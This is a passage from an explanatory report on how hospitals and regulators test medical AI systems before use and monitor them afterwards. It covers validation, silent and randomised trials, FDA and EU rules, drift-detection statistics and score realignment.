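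This is good evidence that the screen's design matters, although the trial can't show which signals helped. Errors that researchers insert may also be easier for other LLMs to spot than natural ones. If a case is unfamiliar to all the models, they could agree on a wrong answer and show a green light.

An AI scribe could link each sentence of a note to the few seconds of audio behind it. A doctor who doubted a finding of nerve damage could then click on it and hear the patient's result read out as "null demyelination". The evidence for such links is indirect. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, requiring an LLM to support important facts with quotations modestly reduced unsafe notes, but software checked those quotations against the transcript, whereas here a doctor would check the note against the audio.

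Links also can't reveal omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. The software could help by highlighting the parts of the conversation that no sentence in the note refers to.

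## Testing before clinical or public use

Clearer screens and referral rules can limit the harm from wrong answers, but a buyer also needs to know in advance how often a system will be wrong. Six kinds of test help estimate this. Developers usually run the first few, and the hospital or public body that will use the system has to run or host most of the others.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
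|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Whether the model merely memorised its training cases | How it performs anywhere else |
| External validation | Whether it still works at some other sites | Whether it will work at the next one |
| Stress test | Which chosen changes break it | How often those changes occur, or what happens under changes nobody considered |
| Local validation | How accurate it is on the buyer's own past cases | Whether it copes with live data |
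| Silent trial | How accurate it is on live cases | What staff will do with its output |
| Randomised trial | Whether people are better off with it | Whether a later version, or another site, would do as well |

Held-out data are cases that developers set aside before training. They come from the same source as the training data, so testing on them doesn't expose shortcuts the model learned from that source. Developers should split the data by patient rather than by image, since two X-rays of the same person can be so alike that the second is hardly a new case.

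External validation tests a model on data from another site or period. Part 7 of *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review in which most deep learning models did worse on external data, and almost a quarter lost more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true share may be higher, because only a minority of medical AI systems undergo external validation and developers have little reason to publish bad results.

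### How to write a stress test

An external test often changes the scanners, the patients and the record-keeping together, so testers can't tell which change caused a bad score. A stress test changes one chosen condition and keeps the rest the same. Part 4 of the same guide recommends testing a system on images with severe metal artefacts (the streaks that implants leave on a scan) and unusual anatomy before it influences anyone's care.

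To compare a diagnostic model's performance across scanners, testers would ideally image the same patients on each machine. This is practical for ultrasound or retinal photographs, but a second X-ray means more radiation, so testers can instead compare different patients matched by age and stage of disease. They should use the same decision threshold for every scanner and measure sensitivity and specificity, because AUROC can stay the same when the model's scores shift.

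To test a system on poor images, testers can blur, darken or crop good images with confirmed diagnoses, or save them in another file format. They should count wrong answers separately from images the system refuses to grade. Differences between patient groups are harder to imitate. Darkening a photograph of a rash, for example, doesn't reproduce how inflammation looks on dark skin, so this test needs images from real patients. Clinicians should read the same images to show whether those cases are also harder for people to diagnose.

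*Translation.* Negation is easy to test with pairs of sentences such as "Take this tablet if you have a fever" and "Do not take this tablet if you have a fever". A bilingual rater reads only the translation and says whether a patient with a fever should take the tablet. Testers can then replace everyday words with specialist terms, such as "blood thinner" with "anticoagulant", and repeat the test in every language and in both directions. The sentences should be new, because a system may have been trained on published ones.

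*Transcription.* Testers can start with the accent test suggested earlier for AI scribes, in which several people read the same script. They can then insert pauses of one, ten and thirty seconds, mix in a second voice at different volumes, and swap drug names that sound alike, such as hydroxyzine (for itching) and hydralazine (for high blood pressure). They should transcribe each recording more than once, since the text Whisper made up often changed between runs.

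The buyer should set a required average and a minimum for each condition before seeing any results. For example:

| Use | Required average | Minimum in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity | 80% for both on every scanner, in every patient group and on poor images |
| Translation | 95% of sentences keep their meaning | 90% in every language and direction, for specialist terms and for negated sentences |
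| Transcription | Word error rate of at most 10% | At most 20% for every accent and with overlapping speech; 98% of drug names right; invented text in at most 1% of silent recordings |

These figures are only illustrations. The right ones depend on how much harm an error does and how well people manage without the system.

A system can meet the required average and still have a dangerous weakness. Suppose a tenth of the test sentences contain a negation, and a translation system gets 70% of those right and 98% of the others. Its average is 95.2%, which meets the requirement, but it gets nearly a third of the negated sentences wrong. The average is still needed, because a system that only just passed every minimum could be worse overall than what people use now. Ontario's procurement of AI scribes set no minimum for accuracy.

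Small samples make a minimum hard to enforce. If a system catches 45 of 50 cancers on one scanner, its observed sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 78%. If it catches 90 of 100, that lower limit rises to 82%. A cautious buyer would compare the lower limit with the minimum, so the system would meet a minimum of 80% only with the larger sample.

Testing under too many conditions also makes a good system more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. It is better to choose a few important conditions and test each on many cases.

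### Should every hospital run its own test?

In their letter to *Nature Medicine*, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that validation on external datasets is the wrong test to rely on before deployment, though it is the usual one. Researchers often choose these datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will buy the product. Passing on one or two of them is therefore weak evidence that the product will work at the next hospital.

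Some models may not be suited to use outside the place where they were developed. A model that predicts which patients will be readmitted depends on local habits of care as well as biology. If such a model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, according to the letter, "one would have to question how that was possible". A model's usefulness also depends on how local staff respond to it, which data from elsewhere can't show.

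Youssef and colleagues want each hospital to test a model on its own past records, run it silently, fine-tune it on the data from the silent phase, and repeat the tests at intervals. They point out that software engineers already monitor and update models this way. However, the letter contains no experiment comparing the two approaches and no estimate of what repeated testing would cost a hospital.

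Testing takes considerable work because someone has to collect representative cases and confirm the correct diagnosis for each. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, propose a minimum standard for hospitals without data scientists. Before installation, the radiology department compares the AI's output with radiologists' readings or another accepted standard on a local test set, and breaks down the results by scanner, imaging protocol and care setting. After installation, it tracks the number of alerts and how often radiologists override them. They suggest a team of a radiologist, an IT representative, a medical physicist, a quality and safety lead, and a contact at the vendor.

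Even a well-staffed small hospital may not see enough patients to measure a system's accuracy precisely. If it has 20 confirmed cases of a disease in a year and the system catches 18, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Repeating the test every year would not reliably reveal a moderate decline in sensitivity.

Most hospitals also couldn't do the proposed fine-tuning on their own. Awais and Rehman say that hospitals should be expected to validate a product locally and may be able to adjust its threshold, but that retraining it will almost always require the vendor and a regulatory review.

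Other researchers would keep external validation. *From bedside to bench* calls it essential for any tool that will be used outside the setting where it was developed, because it tests whether the relation between inputs and outcomes holds for other patients and health systems. It also accepts that no tool is ever "fully validated" and that external validation must be repeated. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), whom Youssef and colleagues cite, explain in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that patients and measurement methods vary between places and change over time, so one good result can't establish that a model works. This is a reason to test more often and in more places, not to give up external tests.

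*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes a middle position, recommending local validation and a silent phase for a model that one hospital will use, and putting more weight on external validation for a model intended for use at multiple sites. Products on general sale belong in the second group.

External tests can also expose shortcuts that local ones miss. A model that relies on recognising a hospital's portable X-ray machine could pass every local test until the hospital replaces the machine. A hospital choosing between ten products also can't test all of them itself, so local tests shouldn't entirely replace external ones. But a hospital can't set its threshold from external results, as the Grampian clinic's experience with Mia showed. It can best use external results to choose which products to test locally,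 then use the local results to decide whether to install one and at what threshold. Small hospitals with the same equipment could pool their cases for local tests.

### Silent trials

At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether a child with a swollen kidney will need surgery for a blockage. The initial dataset had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children. On a randomly chosen fifth of these scans, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, with 92% sensitivity and 69% specificity.

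The team then ran the model on new patients from August to December 2020 without showing its predictions to the doctors who treated them. The AUROC was 0.50. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 0%, which means the model classed all 523 scans as obstructed. If doctors had relied on it, healthy children might have had invasive tests they didn't need.

The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the blockage on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, which had changed from JPEG to PNG. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before analysing them, the AUROC rose to 0.84.

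This is unusually clear evidence of an out-of-distribution failure, because the children and the scans were the same and only the file format differed. The new format wouldn't have made the images harder for a doctor to read. Testing on held-out images could not have found the problem, since those images had all been through the original process.

Specificity was still only 26%, so the team retrained the model on both sets of scans and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans from 202 children. The retrained model had an AUROC of 0.92, with 99% sensitivity and 52% specificity. Results for some groups remain uncertain. A version that also used the child's age and the side of the kidney correctly flagged all six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls. With so few scans, the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%, even if all six came from different girls.

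A silent trial can also improve how a hospital sets up a product. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how an NHS team ran a chest X-ray system silently and used the findings to choose its settings and prepare its safety documents. *From prediction to practice* reports a 13-month silent test, at another hospital, of a model that predicts missed MRI appointments. The AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.65 on the validation data. A change in how staff fill in a form may have weakened the model. Its most important input was the recorded reason for the appointment, and the share marked "None Given" had fallen from about 13–15% in the training years to 5–6% by the time the hospital began to act on the predictions.

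According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. A clinic that finds six cancers among the 1,000 women it screens each month would need about 17 months to find 100, and longer to learn which women with normal results later developed cancer.

A silent trial can't measure automation bias, because nobody sees the AI's output. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds that such a trial can't directly show whether AI reduces pathologists' workload. The answers used to score the AI may also be debatable. In the Toronto trial, a kidney counted as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, so the trial partly measured whether the AI agreed with the surgeons.

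There is still no standard way to run silent trials. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched for studies of clinical AI after development and found only 18 that met their criteria. These included the Toronto trial and a study by Schinkel and colleagues, in which a blood-culture model remained stable while doctors couldn't see its output. El Arab and colleagues also cite a 2026 review of silent trials by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that researchers use different terms, report different things and have no formal guidance to follow. A vendor's claim that its product "passed a silent trial" therefore means little without the details. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, introduce an international collaboration that promotes local evaluation of this kind.

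### Randomised trials

To find out whether a system helps patients, researchers can randomly assign patients, clinicians or clinics to work with or without it. In one American trial, an AI system read electrocardiograms and alerted doctors to patients whose hearts might be pumping weakly. Among 22,641 adults at 45 primary care sites, doctors newly diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients when they had the system and 1.6% when they didn't. The extra diagnoses may lead to useful treatment, but this result doesn't show that patients lived longer.

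*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the trial and eight other studies of AI in live use. Six of the nine were randomised. The systems consistently improved the process of care, for example by shortening the time to antibiotics. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomised. In the only randomised trial designed mainly to measure deaths, the benefit was concentrated in patients whom the algorithm classified as high-risk.

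Heart medicine has more trials. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* found 31, and 29 of them enrolled a total of nearly 1.7 million patients. But one trial enrolled 92% of those patients, and the median enrollment was 455.

That is too few to detect most effects on serious outcomes. Suppose 2% of patients have a bad outcome and AI reduces this to 1.5%. A trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the time it ended, the vendor might have replaced the software. Randomised trials therefore make most sense for systems that many hospitals will use and that could do serious harm. Later versions of these systems will still need cheaper tests.

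### The evidence behind 1,357 American devices

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial register | 12 | 0.9% |
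| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial of an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or disability | 3 | 0.2% |

The paper describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its table classes four of them as retrospective. Twenty-five of the trials enrolled no more than 500 people, and 28 measured only diagnostic accuracy or another indirect outcome. Only nine reported results for any subgroup, so even the tested devices could have weaknesses like those found on darker skin.

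The true number of trials is probably higher. The researchers found registrations through links on FDA summary pages, some of which they couldn't read in full, and they did not search for unregistered studies. They counted no trial known to have been run in a single country other than the United States, so they appear to have missed Sweden's MASAI trial, which tested Transpara, an FDA-cleared breast-screening product. It is fairer to conclude that very few devices have public evidence of benefit to patients. The study also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it can't show that AI devices have weaker evidence than others.

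Most of the devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different questions of safety.

The case for this rule is that the tenth product that marks possible bleeding on head scans does much the same job as the ninth, so a laboratory comparison may be enough to show that it is no worse. Requiring a new trial for each product would delay improvements and favour large companies. Abulibdeh and colleagues themselves note that software can be obsolete before a trial ends. They also acknowledge that the FDA has monitoring methods that are not public, so a lack of published evidence doesn't prove a lack of oversight.

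This reasoning depends on the quality of the first device's evidence. If that device was never tested well, equivalence to it proves little. Small losses can also add up over successive products. If the first has 95% sensitivity and each of the next five is two points worse than the one before, the last has 85%. And two products can be equivalent on the maker's test images but respond very differently to images from a new scanner.

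Abulibdeh and colleagues propose testing on diverse past data before clearance, a study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 patients afterwards. Testing on past data would expose the most failures on unfamiliar inputs before release. The trial would often be too small to detect a change in rare outcomes, as the calculation above shows.

### What the law requires before release

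American law has two other main routes for diagnostic AI. The maker of a new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route by showing that the device is safe and effective without relying on a predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. None of the three routes requires a test at each hospital that will use the product. Translation and transcription software usually needs no FDA review unless its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

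In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs a diagnosis in Class IIa or above, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. The maker must also evaluate the clinical evidence, but can often use existing data instead of running a new trial.

The EU's AI Act will place further duties on makers of diagnostic AI that a notified body must assess, because it classes such systems as high-risk. Makers will have to use test data that reflect the places and people the system is meant for, state its accuracy, and design it for human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to other high-risk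 systems. Meanwhile, makers of diagnostic AI must still meet the medical device rules.

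## Monitoring and correcting a system in use

A system that passed every test before release can still get worse in use, because hospitals replace scanners, the mix of patients changes and suppliers update their software. Engineers call such changes drift when they build up over time at one site. A hospital can look for drift by tracking the system's accuracy, but this is often the slowest way to detect it.

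### Why accuracy is slow to reveal a problem

Measuring a system's accuracy requires knowing the correct answers, which often arrive late or never. A biopsy can confirm a flagged cancer within weeks, but a cancer that everyone missed may stay hidden until the patient has symptoms or returns for her next screening. A clinic that hands out a machine-translated leaflet may never learn whether the translation was right.

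Many serious diseases are also rare, so even a large decline takes a long time to confirm. Suppose a breast-screening system's sensitivity falls from p₀ = 90% to p₁ = 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a standard test at the 5% level, a clinic needs this many confirmed cancers:

n = [(1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]² ≈ 86

At 6 cancers per 1,000 screens, finding 86 cancers takes about 14,300 screens. A clinic that screens 1,000 women a month would need more than 14 months, and in that time the system would miss about nine more cancers than before. If the problem affects only one of the clinic's four machines, finding that many cancers on that machine would take nearly five years.

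### Inputs, outputs and confirmed errors

Hospitals can get faster warnings from the inputs. The detectors described earlier judge one input at a time, but software can also compare a batch of recent cases with a batch from a period when the system worked well. A common test, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a similarity measure k that is close to 1 for two very similar images and close to 0 for two very different ones:

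MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If nothing has changed, an old image resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each batch but 0.5 between them, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. To check whether chance could explain this, the software mixes the two batches, splits them at random and recalculates, perhaps 999 times. If only four random splits give a value of 0.2 or more, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005.

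The same test works on a model's outputs, though a simple count may be enough. If a system normally flags 5% of 250 women a week, staff expect 12 or 13 flags. A jump to 10% would give about 25, which is unlikely to be chance. A clinic could use this count to quickly notice a scanner upgrade like the one in Grampian.

When correct answers do arrive, a control chart can use each one immediately. One common type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, keeps a running total S that starts at zero and never falls below it:

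new S = max(0, old S + w)

If the chart is set to detect a rise in the share of missed cancers from 10% to 20%, each missed cancer adds w = log(0.20 / 0.10) = 0.69 to S, and each one caught adds w = log(0.80 / 0.90) = −0.12. The chart raises an alarm when S reaches a limit. If the limit is 2, three misses in a row will trigger it, as will any four misses among ten consecutive cancers.

If the miss rate doubles, this chart raises an alarm after about 32 cancers on average, or just over five months at the same clinic. It also raises a false alarm about once every 180 cancers, or every two and a half years. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real decline.

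### What each kind of monitoring misses

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of detecting data drift on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. During the first wave of COVID-19, the AUROC of a model that looks for 14 findings stayed fairly stable. A test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the change in patients, but after a delay. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the stable AUROC doesn't prove that the model coped well with it.

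The combined test was also much more sensitive to some changes than others. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The test was more sensitive with larger batches, detecting a 40% increase in men with 4,000 images per batch but no increase in men with 500. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

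A change in the inputs may also do no harm. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a model that classifies tissue images as tumour or normal. They compared three hospitals that used the same make of scanner with two that used other makes. Besides input tests, they used an index of the model's confidence:

confidence index = 2 × average of |p_i − 0.5|

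Here p_i is the probability of a tumour in image i. The index is 1 if every probability is 0 or 1, and 0 if every probability is 0.5.

| Compared with the three reference hospitals | Hospital with a Hamamatsu scanner | Hospital with a Philips scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift (Mahalanobis distance, relative to normal variation) | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |
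| Change in AUROC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

By this measure, the inputs had shifted more at the hospital where the model did slightly better than before. The confidence index moved in the same direction as accuracy at both hospitals, but two hospitals are too few to show that it usually does. The ranges come from 20 batches per hospital, but each hospital's batches share a scanner and staining, so they aren't independent tests. Every batch was half tumour and half normal, so the study doesn't show how the index behaves when tumour prevalence changes. A model can also become more confident as its inputs get stranger, in which case the index would rise while accuracy fell.

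*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows why an input test can raise an alarm when nothing important has changed. The study's two chest X-ray classifiers turn each image into 1,024 numbers, and many combinations of these numbers don't affect the last layer's output. The researchers changed only those combinations, so every output stayed the same. A test on the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, while a test on the outputs never did.

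They also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, for example by blurring them. The internal test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. Changes in the average output best predicted how much worse the models' probabilities became, but the internal test best predicted a loss in AUROC. The evidence is limited because the image changes were artificial and neither classifier met the accuracy standard the team had set in advance.

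Neither kind of test can detect a pure concept shift, so hospitals also need to check some of the system's answers. Kore and colleagues sensibly suggest using a drift alarm to decide when to pay experts to check a new set of cases.

### What hospitals have caught

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it developed itself. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Automated alerts report crashes every day, staff review usage and changes in the images every week, and each algorithm has an annual review. They describe four problems in detail:

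| Signal | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly runs of a tool that maps nerve fibres fell to zero | Scans had a new description, so the software stopped sending them to the tool | New routing rules |
| Weekly runs of a tool that outlines the prostate fell to zero | A change in the hospital's computer systems had cut it off | Retired, because another tool was available |
| Staff reviewed far more body-composition results than usual | One new user was reviewing them by mistake | Better training materials |
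| A tool that outlines blood vessels in the head and neck often crashed | New CT scanners produced larger images and thinner slices | Routing rules that excluded those images, and work on a new model |

The last of these was an OOD failure, since the developers had used only images from an older type of CT scanner. Staff could easily notice each crash because the tool produced nothing, but the crashes looked different from one another, and staff found the pattern only at the annual review. Meanwhile, specialists had to outline the vessels from scratch, which took a median of 44 minutes instead of 19.

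Cook and colleagues report no decline in diagnostic accuracy. Accuracy may not have declined, or the monitoring may have been better at showing whether the tools ran than whether they were right. For three tools, the clinic can measure accuracy without extra work because it saves the outlines that specialists have corrected. Correct answers are harder to collect for most diagnostic products.

Hospitals without such a team could share a monitoring service. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of one at two NHS trusts with two commercial chest X-ray products. In a federated service, each hospital analyses its own images and shares only summary results. The study simulated live use with 898 past X-rays at one site and 564 at the other. Some of the researchers worked for the company that sells the platform.

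At the first site, the service flagged 78 X-rays as unusual, and most of them had quality problems such as poor positioning. The researchers had chosen a threshold that would flag just under a tenth of almost any batch, so the count is not very informative.

The service also ran CUSUM charts on how often each product reported each finding, adjusted for the patient's age and sex. The charts signalled a change for three of one product's findings and one of the other's. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 40 charts would produce about two by chance. The charts tracked the products' outputs, not confirmed errors, so they could not show whether either product had become less accurate.

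The service's third measure was how often readers agreed with the AI. Over ten sessions in three months, agreement at the second site rose from about 70% to just over 80%. The rise could reflect automation bias or well-founded trust, and the study had no correct answers to check the readings against, so it couldn't distinguish the two. The researchers also lost the second site's input and output data because the platform deleted them after 30 days. A hospital that wants to investigate a slow decline in performance will need to keep its records much longer.

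### Realigning scores after an equipment change

If a new scanner shifts a model's scores but still ranks patients well, a hospital may be able to correct the scores without any diagnoses. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, give a method with three steps:

1. Collect the model's scores for recent patients on the new scanner and for a reference group on the old one.
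2. For each new score s, find the share of new patients who score no higher, F_new(s).
3. Replace s with the score that has the same rank in the reference group:

aligned score = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))

For example, if a score of 0.6 is higher than 90% of scores on the new scanner, and 0.4 was higher than 90% on the old one, a new score of 0.6 becomes 0.4. The threshold can then stay the same, and the AUROC does not change.

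The team, which included staff from Kheiron, the maker of Mia, trained a breast-screening model and set its threshold on images from Hologic scanners. They then tested it on images from three other makes of scanner. The table gives sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

| Scanner | Before realignment | After realignment |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | 0.295 | 0.651 |
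| Siemens | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Realignment more than doubled the result on the IMS Giotto scanner. On the other two scanners, it largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity but did not improve the sum of the two. Data from as few as 250 women were enough to fit the correction, and many clinics screen that many in days. In a simulation where a software update suddenly made images sharper, the method used the previous two weeks of scores to adapt quickly.

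The method assumes that the share of patients with the disease has stayed about the same. Because it matches new scores to the old spread of scores, it always flags about the same share of patients, however many are ill. The classifier in the first section's example flagged 116 of 1,000 people when 2% were ill and 260 when 20% were. If a hospital mistakes the rise in flagged patients for a scanner problem and realigns the scores, the classifier still flags only 116, so it misses at least 84 of the 200 ill patients.

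Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the patients' characteristics too, and suggest waiting a few days before applying a correction so that a person can look for other causes. If the hospital knows the new prevalence, it can choose a reference group with the same prevalence. None of these steps helps if the new scanner has made the model worse at ranking patients.

### Retraining, audits and the off switch

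A model that ranks patients badly may need retraining on recent cases, but the diagnoses for those cases can contain the old system's mistakes. If the AI and the radiologists together miss 10 of 100 cancers, those 10 cases may be labeled healthy in the new training data, and the next model will learn to miss similar cancers. Diagnoses from doctors who saw the AI's output may also repeat its errors.

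Retraining can also damage a model's existing skills, as when Whisper was trained to ignore silence but then failed to transcribe speech. Developers should test each new version on old cases as well as new ones, run it alongside the current version without using its output, and keep the current version ready to restore. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that patients face higher risks from systems that keep learning in use and from those that work without a clinician.

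The second risk arises partly because nobody checks the answers. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) considers letting AI report normal chest X-rays on its own, which British rules currently forbid. Hospitals would no longer have radiologists' reports to compare with the AI's, so the article suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that AI calls normal.

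The sample has to be large. If one in 200 of these X-rays shows something important, a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none of them. It takes about 600 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Radiologists should read the sample among their ordinary cases, without knowing what the AI concluded.

The audit sample must also change as the mix of patients changes. Kore and colleagues describe an audit that always checks 90 men and 10 women. If a system is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, the audit shows about 91% accuracy. If the hospital's patients become 90% women, true accuracy falls to about 81%, but the audit still shows about 91%.

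An alarm is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. A hospital should decide in advance who can switch a system off, what results would require doing so, and how staff will work without it. The University of Michigan could switch off its sepsis alerts because doctors and nurses still monitored patients in the usual way. A screening service that had replaced half its radiologists with AI would find it much harder to switch the system off. It may be enough to stop using a system for some inputs, as when Mayo stopped sending large CT images to the blood-vessel tool but kept using it for other images.

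### Translation and transcription services that change without notice

A hospital that uses an online translation or transcription service may not know when the supplier replaces the model. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that the same can happen inside a medical device built on another company's AI. An update can make a model better or worse, as the earlier results for Whisper and Google's Somali translations suggest.

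A hospital can check for such changes by sending the service the same private set of sentences or recordings every week. Since the inputs stay the same, any change in the results must come from the service or from random variation between runs. Sending each item several times at the start shows how much random variation to expect. Software can then pick out the translations that have changed, so bilingual staff need to read only those.

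Suppose a hospital tests its translation service on the same 200 sentences in one language each month. One month, the service translates 190 correctly. The next month, it gets 12 of those wrong and 2 of the other 10 right. If its underlying accuracy had not changed, each of these 14 differences would be equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, and 12 or more would be declines only about 0.6% of the time. The hospital should ask the supplier what happened, and perhaps stop using the service for that language.

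To monitor transcription, the hospital can rerun the recordings from its stress tests. Those recordings can't reveal a change in the patients, such as the arrival of refugees who speak another dialect, so staff also need to check a sample of real conversations. They can't do this if the vendor deletes the audio before anyone can review it. The hospital can also track how often the service refuses to translate, how much clinicians edit its notes, and how often it writes text where a voice detector finds no speech.

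A contract can require the supplier to give notice of updates and keep the old version available for a time. A hospital can avoid unannounced changes by running its own copy of a downloadable model such as Whisper, but then it has to find and fix faults itself.

### American rules on changes after approval

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let the FDA approve certain changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA guidance from December 2024 says that a plan for an AI device should contain:

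- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on images from new scanners
- the methods and data for making and testing each change, with the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

The maker can then make those changes without another submission if it follows the plan. For example, a plan could allow score realignment if the maker first confirmed that prevalence had not changed.

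In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift. The outcome of that request is unclear. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still not final. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is one of the FDA's main aims for the next 12 months.

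On 18 August, the FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is not policy and is open for comment until 19 October. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper raises the possibility of requiring makers to monitor the general-purpose model underneath their product as well as the product itself. This requirement would address the problem of unannounced model updates, at least for medical devices.

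Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before release if it is monitored more afterwards. This could be reasonable for failures that show up within days, such as a sudden jump in the number of patients flagged. It would be much riskier for missed diagnoses, since a clinic could take more than a year to confirm even a ten-point fall in sensitivity.
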